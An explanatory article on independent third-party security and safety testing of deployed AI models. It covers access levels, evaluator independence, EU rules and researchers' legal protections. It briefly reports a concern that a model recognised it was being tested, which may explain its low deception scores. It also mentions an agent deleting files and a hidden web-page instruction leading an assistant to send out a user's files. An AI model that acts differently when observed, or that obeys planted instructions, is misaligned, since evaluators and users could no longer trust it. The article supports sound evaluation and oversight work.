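# Independent third-party security and safety analysis of deployed AI models

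## What independent analysis of a deployed model is

Independent third-party analysis of a deployed AI model is testing by researchers whom the model's developer does not employ, pay or select. A model is deployed once people outside the developer can use it through a product such as a chat assistant, send it requests from other software through a programming interface (API), or download its trained parameters, known as weights. The practice borrows from computer security, where outsiders have examined commercial software for decades. Most of the debate about it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as no more than a year behind the state of the art.

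People outside a developer can examine a model once it is in use, but Brundage and colleagues find that most of them get the same access as ordinary users. They also find that it is unclear how long the results stay valid, because developers keep changing their systems. Outside analysis sometimes leads to changes. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that during a public trial of flaw reporting on the open language model OLMo, its developers rewrote the documentation to rule out legal advice as a use. That trial had the developer's full cooperation, which researchers testing a commercial model cannot count on.

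### The model and the system around it

A model is a set of trained parameters that turns an input into an output. Few people use a frontier model on its own. The deployed system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search or code execution, and checks on accounts for signs of misuse.

One brand name can cover many systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, uses Anthropic's Claude as an example. Claude comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and users reach it through a website, an API or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Two researchers who both report a problem "in Claude" may therefore have tested different systems. Developers consulted for the study said they need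 to know the model, version, access channel and user's location before they can fix a flaw.

Outsiders usually test the whole system because they cannot access a hosted model, one that runs only on its provider's servers, by itself. This makes some results hard to interpret. A hosted model may fail to answer a dangerous question because of its training, the system prompt, a filter or a lack of knowledge, and the tester sees the same unhelpful reply in each case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that safeguards on the commercial product can hide the upper limit of the model's capabilities, and that caps on requests may keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

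It is also useful to test the whole system, because that is what people use. The software around a model can significantly change its performance even when the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging an entire system, or the organisation behind it, from one component alone. Testing a commercial product gives good evidence of what a customer can get out of it, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a researcher can study the model alone but learns little about the filters and account checks of a company that sells access to it.

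### Three kinds of analyst

A model's developer knows the most about it and has the deepest access to it, but also has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams are pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early.

An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that study dangerous capabilities and behaviour in frontier models. The agreement may give the evaluator access to early versions of a model and some confidential information. In return, the developer gains substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work, usually through a contract whose terms outsiders cannot see.

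A third party, in the strict sense, has no such agreement. It may be an academic group, a security researcher or a customer deciding whether to buy. Third parties choose their own questions and need nobody's approval for their conclusions, but they work with whatever the developer offers to the public.

Much of the literature uses "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, who would be called invited evaluators in the stricter vocabulary. The loose usage can also make two accurate statements look contradictory. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors whom companies select,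 while Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The first statement is about the evidence behind safety claims, and the second is about outside assessments in general. Together, they suggest that uninvited work is common but has little influence on the official case for a model's safety.

National AI institutes are harder to classify. The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the second half of 2026. Both are public bodies, so no developer employs them, but for closed models they mostly act as invited evaluators because their early access depends on agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US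 government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major US frontier developers had joined the voluntary American scheme. In its announcement that month, CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, that the agreements also cover assessment after deployment, and that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Ordinary customers do not get these versions. An institute acts as a third party when it downloads an open-weight model and tests it without asking the developer.

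An evaluator that is independent of developers may still be subject to government control. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although its internal testing continued. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent head. AP also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people who spoke about the change thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings. Evaluations that nobody outside government can read do not help researchers or buyers judge a product.

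### Before and after release

Release changes who can test a model, and also what a finding can achieve.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | The developer and the evaluators it invites | Anyone with an account, within the terms of use, or with hardware that can run downloaded weights |
| Which version they test | A candidate for release or an earlier checkpoint, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The product on offer, with its safeguards, which the provider can alter at any time |
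| How long they have | Often days, rarely more than a few weeks | No fixed end, though a particular version may disappear |
| What the result can still change | Whether the model goes out, when, and with which safeguards | Filters, documentation and later versions; copies of downloaded weights stay in circulation |

Evaluators sometimes have very little time with a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week (one week, elsewhere in the paper) to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try basic prompting, but usually lack the time to design a new test or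 repeat one that failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also illustrates why evaluators need time and information. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo raised the concern that it might have recognised that it was being tested. A score alone is not enough to determine whether that explains the low rates. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts would help, though an evaluator with only a few days would have little time to read them. During a 20-day evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the tested version ends up too different from the one customers receive.

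The argument for early testing is that it can prevent harm altogether, whereas once a model is public, people can misuse a dangerous capability before any outsider finds it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK and US institutes that found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release. An early finding can also delay or stop a launch, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides whether it does.

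Testing a model after release requires no invitation from the developer, and it examines the product as people use it. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered during development. They also argue that outside experts and users bring subject knowledge and methods the developer may lack. For example, a doctor who tries a chat assistant on questions patients actually ask may notice an error that a general benchmark does not cover.

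After release, a provider may train the model further, change how several copies of it work together, or alter how it runs to save money. Developers often make such changes without giving outside evaluators early access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks. Customers may no longer have the version evaluators first tested, so evaluators have to test again to find out whether their findings still hold.

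Some questions are also better suited to an uninvited tester. One is whether a provider would notice someone spreading a harmful project over several accounts, in requests that each look innocent. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment from the provider would undermine such a test. The researcher therefore needs ordinary accounts and may have to break the terms of use. This is one reason people have proposed safe harbours, in which providers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

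Testing a model after release has two main weaknesses. The model may cause harm before anyone tests it, and outside testers can examine only what the developer makes publicly available. A company may use a powerful system only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and an outsider with an ordinary account can't examine either.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and levels of access

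A flaw is any behaviour or weakness of an AI system that could cause harm, with or without an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security property, such as the confidentiality of a user's data. If an AI agent asked to tidy a folder permanently deletes critical files, it has a safety flaw, even though nobody attacked it. If a stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and an assistant reading the page for its user follows the instruction and sends the user's private files to the stranger, the assistant has a security vulnerability.

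Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability more broadly, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "hazard" almost identically; the difference is that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard". Jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, don't fit neatly into either security or safety, because they involve someone working against the system's defences but may result in harmful text without a breach of anyone's data.

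The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of problem have different histories. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) told AI researchers that software security had reporting channels, legal guidance from the US Department of Justice, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope. He saw nothing comparable for the wider range of AI flaws. That has partly changed. By 2026, Longpre and colleagues could compare 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found the systems inconsistent with one another, and several accept only vulnerabilities.

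An analyst's findings depend partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the analyst sends inputs to a system and sees only its outputs. With grey-box access, the analyst also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, the analyst can see and change everything, including the weights. A third party normally has black-box access to a hosted model and white-box access to an open-weight one.

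Researchers draw the borders between these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access may include seeing the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning), while Brundage and colleagues classify this as grey-box access. Even setting aside the dispute over how much access is enough, a reader comparing two evaluations therefore needs to know what each analyst could see.

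An analyst who finds a flaw must decide whom to tell and when. Under coordinated disclosure, the analyst tells the system's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *To Err is AI* explains that disclosure gives users and the companies that build on a model the information they need to act safely, but can also guide attackers to a flaw before a patch is ready. Delaying publication is a compromise between these two effects. AI complicates disclosure because one attack may work on several developers' models. Those who receive a report do not usually pass it on, so the analyst may have to contact each company separately.

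## Getting access to the model

An outside researcher can get access to a deployed model through the public product, a paid API, a developer's programme for researchers, or a download of the weights. These routes differ in cost and in what they reveal about the model. The developer can refuse a researcher access by any route except the download.

### Four routes to a deployed model

The public product is usually the cheapest way to get access. Anyone can open a free or subscription account with a chat assistant and test what ordinary customers use, with its filters in place. The tester usually can't see the system prompt or tell exactly which version produced an answer. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed researchers in the field. They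 found that most developers disclosed too little about model versions and extra filters for other researchers to reproduce a study. They also found that developers enforcing their terms of service may suspend or close the accounts of people doing evaluations or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

Researchers can use a paid interface to send requests from a program and collect thousands of responses, and they can often choose a named version of the model. Many interfaces also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often could not get access to base models (versions not yet trained to act as assistants) or to the filters and moderation systems around a model. Results from the interface may not hold for the chat product, since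 the two can run with different system prompts and filters.

Researchers pay for each request they send to a model, and Harrington and Vermeulen call the cost of robust research an inequitable barrier to entry. Free software removes part of that cost. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in June that the UK AI Security Institute had released its testing framework, Inspect, with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Researchers who use it still have to pay for the model's answers, and the provider can close their accounts.

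Some developers subsidise use of the interface for researchers who apply to a programme. The developer decides who gets in, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that it can favour research that matches its own priorities or threatens its business less. Applicants may learn little about how the developer chose. Researchers who accept credits also fit the strict definition of a third party less well, because the developer has selected them and covered part of the cost. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create a programme with an independent mediator between researchers and developers.

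Once a researcher has downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no technical way to cut off access. The researcher can inspect every internal value, train the model further, and repeat a test years later on an identical copy. This mainly requires hardware, which is expensive for the largest models, and the skill to run it. Licence terms still apply, and the developer may keep the weights of its next model private. The researcher doesn't get the training data or the developer's internal test results unless the developer publishes those too.

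None of these routes gives a researcher records of how people use a hosted model. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the developers they studied shared no information about usage trends. They point to a possible legal route in Europe, Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. Two research and advocacy groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used this article to ask Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant. The article could cover a model that such a platform offers as a feature, but may not cover a stand-alone assistant.

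### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for describing the access an outside evaluator receives. They divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

One scale for access to the model itself runs from black-box to white-box. An evaluator with black-box access may still receive far more than a customer does. For example, the developer may let the evaluator switch off the filters or use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities (the probability the model gives each possible next word, on a log scale) and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds full control over activations and gradients. Activations are the values a model computes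 while processing an input, and gradients measure how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the result.

Developers can give evaluators information about training data, the configuration of the deployed system, internal evaluations and safety measures. They can disclose each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. For internal evaluations, the minimal form is an assurance. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. The comprehensive form includes full reports and transcripts, which an evaluator can check.

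Charnock and colleagues then combine the three parts into access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, with chain of thought, a helpful-only version and filters the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, available tools, topics covered in safety training, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
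| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model selects words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds running settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

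The paper matches the levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is the paper's own reading of the Code, and it acknowledges that others may read the Code differently. The paper is inconsistent about AL1. The text says that evaluators at this level have too little time to design their own tests, but the table lists at least 20 business days for them.

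The levels fit invited evaluators better than third parties. A customer with an ordinary account doesn't reach even AL1, because they can't use a helpful-only version of the model or turn off the filters. A researcher with downloaded weights has much of AL3's model access and no deadline, but may have less information than AL1 requires. A third party would therefore do better to report its model access, information and time separately than to claim a level.

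### Why the commercial product hides dangerous capabilities

Charnock and colleagues argue that safeguards and request limits make a commercial product an unreliable basis for assessing dangerous capabilities. When a filter blocks help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the tester records a refusal, but the model still has the capability. If someone later gets past the filter, or the provider loosens it, the earlier result will have understated the danger.

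Request limits matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 independent attempts, a tester who can send only 300 requests has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful answer. With 3,000 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. Log-probabilities can help, because they let the tester estimate the odds of an answer directly, with fewer samples.

Developers have reasons to withhold deeper access. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal commercially sensitive details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of weaknesses in the filters. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry technical knowledge from one to another. Outside evaluations also take staff time, especially if the developer must build a secure way to run them.

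Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly achievable today. Their evidence for AL3 is weaker. They report that no outside evaluator has piloted white-box access on a closed model, and some of the technical tools they hope for are still slow or awkward. Secure enclaves, for example, need every party to be online at the same time.

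### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues more broadly against relying on inputs and outputs. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. With only black-box access, an auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

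Audit results can be misleading because they depend on the inputs the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues write that explanations of a model's behavior are often unreliable when they are based only on its outputs.

An auditor with access to gradients can search for failures more efficiently, and fine-tuning can expose capabilities that the model does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests, which they call outside-the-box access. To limit the risk of theft, they describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the model, including the white-box techniques they list, but cannot copy its weights.

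Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits of algorithms, rejected much of this in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. In her view, an audit should establish whether a system is doing harm, such as treating Black patients badly, and the people who repair the system should find out why. She argued that an auditor who also did repairs would have a reason to look for problems that were easy to fix.

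O'Neil also says she doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated actual people. She argues that if a system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, it doesn't matter whether its internal reasoning is bad.

O'Neil's method suits an algorithm that makes the same kind of decision about many people, such as whom to treat or hire, because records of past decisions show how the system treated each group. She gets these records from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on them, but an outsider testing a hosted chat model has no such records. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest collecting data directly from many users, which would help, although the people who volunteer may not resemble other users.

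Even complete records would not be enough to assess dangerous capabilities, because they show harm that has already happened, and an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon before anyone tries. Separating a model from its filter also matters more than O'Neil allows. If a removable filter is all that keeps users from a dangerous capability, that affects how much risk there is, as well as how an engineer might reduce it. It is also hard to show that a system "consistently" passes when people can type anything into it.

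The evidence for deeper access is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues review methods and argue for such access, but they don't compare two audits of the same commercial product. Charnock and colleagues cite more direct evidence, from Che and colleagues (2025) among others, that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompts alone miss. That evidence comes from open-weight models, since outsiders can reach their internals. It gives good reason to distrust a black-box test that finds nothing dangerous in a hosted model, but it doesn't show how much a white-box test of that model would find.

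Both sides also have a professional interest in the answer. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, and O'Neil sells the kind of audit she defends. O'Neil's approach seems sufficient to establish harm from discrimination in a system with good records, but Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the concern is rare or dangerous behaviour in a general-purpose model.

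### What the European Code promises evaluators

Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models, which the Act considers a systemic risk. Signatories make separate promises about outside evaluation before and after a model's release.

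Before release, signatories must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, suitable information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. Signatories must give them adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, that access includes activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

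A signatory can release a model without using outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. Without them, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

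- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought where available

Signatories may provide this access through an interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They must publish criteria for assessing applications, but may set stricter criteria and admit fewer people for the version with fewer safeguards. They may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train their models on the tests without permission.

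Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators from "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, which seems to cover both lawsuits and account closures. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the signatory's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The appendix on evaluation before release contains no similar protection against retaliation.

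These evaluators are not strictly third parties, because the signatory selects them. But they are in a better position than many invited evaluators, since they can apply under public criteria and the signatory has only limited power to hold back their work. The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom a signatory has admitted, so an academic who tests the same model through an ordinary account probably can't rely on it.

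Both sets of promises have an important exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A signatory can use it for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm, compared with a reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
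3. It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model qualifies without that assessment if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. New frontier models will usually outscore such an old reference, so the exception matters more for smaller models and modest updates. The signatory makes this judgement itself and justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office. An outside researcher who doubts the judgement can test it only with the access any customer has.

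The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate". In a call for workshop participants, the European Commission said the AI Office was still working with experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has asked for more detailed guidance on evaluation before and after release, including robust safe harbour provisions.

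According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them, including by demanding access to models, until 2 August 2026. A developer can decline to sign the Code of Practice and show compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. Those requests would give access to the regulator, but not necessarily to independent researchers.

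No signatory is publicly known to have given outside evaluators access to a model after its release under Measure 3.5, though one may have done so without announcing it. A researcher who wants to use the measure should look for the signatory's published criteria and apply under them before starting work.

### Restricted release

Most of these routes depend on the developer selling its model to the public. In 2026, leading developers began to limit some of their most capable systems to selected users. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* puts the early membership at 40 to 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan. By early June, according to *Policy Pulse*,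 Anthropic had expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month, and Business Today reported that initial access was restricted.

Anthropic says it limited access to Mythos to give defenders a head start. It reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Anthropic expects many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. If it is right, early access lets people who maintain important software fix flaws before attackers can use similar models to find them. Giving everyone access immediately would also help attackers.

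Uninvited researchers can't check the claims used to justify the policy. They can't repeat the test behind the 83% figure or tell whether the model is more or less dangerous than Anthropic believes. Critics quoted by The Next Web object that partners learn about vulnerabilities before other companies do.

Anthropic first kept partners' findings inside the programme, then allowed partners to share them with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. This is an improvement for people who run vulnerable software. But partners have Mythos to find flaws in other systems, and The Next Web describes the new rules as covering those flaws. A partner who finds weaknesses in Mythos itself may not be as free to publish them.

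Anthropic's next release gave outsiders more access, but only for a few days. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could test Fable 5's safeguards, but only the vetted defenders could see how the model behaved with some of them lifted. *Policy Pulse* reports that outside testers, invited to try the model before the public could, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request, in more than 1,000 hours.

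A government can also cut off access to a hosted model for everyone at once. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models under export-control powers, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers. The stated reason was a narrow jailbreak in which a user asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that competing models could do the same and that the finding did not justify a recall. *Policy Pulse* relies largely on Anthropic's statement for this account, and the government had published no technical threshold for others to judge the decision by. Independent researchers might have helped settle the disagreement by testing Fable 5 against its competitors, but the order had removed their access too.

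Measure 3.5 could, in principle, restore some of this access. If a developer that has signed the Code sells a safeguarded model in Europe, admitted evaluators can ask for the version with the fewest safeguards. Mythos 5 is roughly that version of Fable 5. It is less clear whether the measure covers models supplied only to chosen partners, because it applies to models "made available on the market". The meaning of that phrase depends on the AI Act, and a developer might argue that it excludes a closed programme.

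Until someone tests that argument, outside scrutiny of restricted models depends mostly on government institutes and other invited evaluators. The US centre has access to unreleased models but is not currently publishing its research, so other researchers have no results from it to examine.

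## Getting permission to test

A researcher who has access to a model may still lack permission to test it. To open an account, they must accept the provider's terms of service, which usually include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Safety research often consists of attempting those uses. For example, to find out whether a chat assistant will help with fraud, a researcher has to ask it to. Usage policies rarely say clearly when research is an exception, so a researcher who finds a flaw this way has probably also broken the contract.

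The provider can then close the account or, in principle, sue. Losing an account can end more than one study, because researchers often need the same account for other work.

### Seven developers' policies in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that popular systems' terms prohibited many of the methods researchers had already used to find flaws, including jailbreaks. Cohere was more permissive. According to a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute by several of the same people, the company allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks through its API if researchers disclosed vulnerabilities properly, but made no explicit legal promise.

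Some developers had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though the paper still described the scope as ambiguous.

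Researchers also had little protection when a developer enforced its terms. Longpre and colleagues found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found neither at Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

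According to the paper, Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. In the clause the paper quotes, Midjourney threatens to recover money from users who knowingly infringe someone else's intellectual property. The clause doesn't mention research, but it could apply to a researcher who deliberately tries to make the model copy a film still.

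This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The paper omits the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what led to each suspension. Its account of how the terms deter research comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and Southen co-wrote the paper. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who gave up on such research or never started, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But researchers who have had trouble with a provider may also be more likely to join a campaign for protection.

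At least one person outside the group has given a similar account. Boucher, who works on online trust and safety, wrote that a service had banned him for red teaming. He was writing in support of a legal exemption for such work, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its usage policy, but many researchers still hesitated to test its models. They suggest that uncertainty leads people to choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of images or tool use. If so, published research may underrepresent serious flaws even where developers rarely suspend anyone.

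### The terms in November 2025

Two later studies examined providers' terms as they stood in November 2025. One, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit research into breaking a model's guardrails, even by people looking for vulnerabilities independently of the company.

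In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of six services: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people read each service's terms and answered the same questions about them, then resolved their disagreements with a colleague. They found explicit bans on jailbreaking and reverse engineering in every set of terms except Google's.

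Researchers should not take this as permission to jailbreak Gemini. Pandit and colleagues counted a linked document only if the terms clearly made it part of the contract. Davidson and colleagues also used Google's separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Both groups had trouble working out which of Google's documents applied.

Other clauses can affect a study even if it involves no jailbreak:

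- OpenAI required its own review and approval before anyone used its services for national security or intelligence purposes. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a way of requesting this.
- Every provider in Pandit and colleagues' study except DeepSeek prohibited consumers from training models on its outputs. This could stop a researcher from using a model's harmful answers to train a filter.
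- Mistral prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. Pandit and colleagues say the terms did not distinguish individual consumers from the companies that have reporting duties under the EU's AI Act.

All six services could suspend or terminate an account for a breach, but none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty. Anthropic's terms also allowed it to degrade the service, but did not define what that meant. If a provider did this without telling a tester, the tester might mistake the poorer answers for the model's normal behaviour.

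Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered some form of human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate accounts. This may be an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic or Google, although the two studies asked different questions.

Neither of the later studies measured how providers enforce their terms, and Davidson and colleagues say their conclusions about research still need interviews with the people affected. As an example of weak enforcement, they note that xAI's terms prohibited users from compromising child safety, yet users were still creating sexualised images of children with its Grok assistant in early January 2026. A ban may therefore deter a careful researcher more than someone who intends harm.

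Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms that would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. That requirement would suit universities, which already have ethics committees, but a security researcher working alone would have to find oversight elsewhere.

Providers can change their terms at any time. The services that Pandit and colleagues examined promised consumers 30 days to accept a change or leave, so a study that lasts several months may begin under one contract and end under another. Researchers should read the current terms before they start and keep a dated copy.

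### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two sets of promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour of the system, including outputs that the usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or take legal action against anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. The company would also:

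- make no claim under US copyright law against a researcher who gets around technical protections
- treat the research as "authorised" under US computer-misuse law
- waive any terms that would forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action

Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the same policy. It would also:

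- not limit research because the results might go against its interests
- run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals
- offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts
- reinstate accounts that it has penalised for good-faith research

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company includes and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt a service, destroy data or harm other users' experience. If they came across another person's data, they would stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete every copy.

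The waiver matters most for ordinary safety research. Without it, a company could promise not to treat a test as hacking and still accuse the researcher of breaking the contract. The promises about accounts are weaker than those about lawsuits, because a company that promises "all reasonable efforts" can still suspend a researcher and explain later.

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Their model wording doesn't say who else would judge. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect researchers to be able to justify their actions in court, but that may not help a student or freelancer who can't afford a lawyer.

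### Attackers who claim to be researchers

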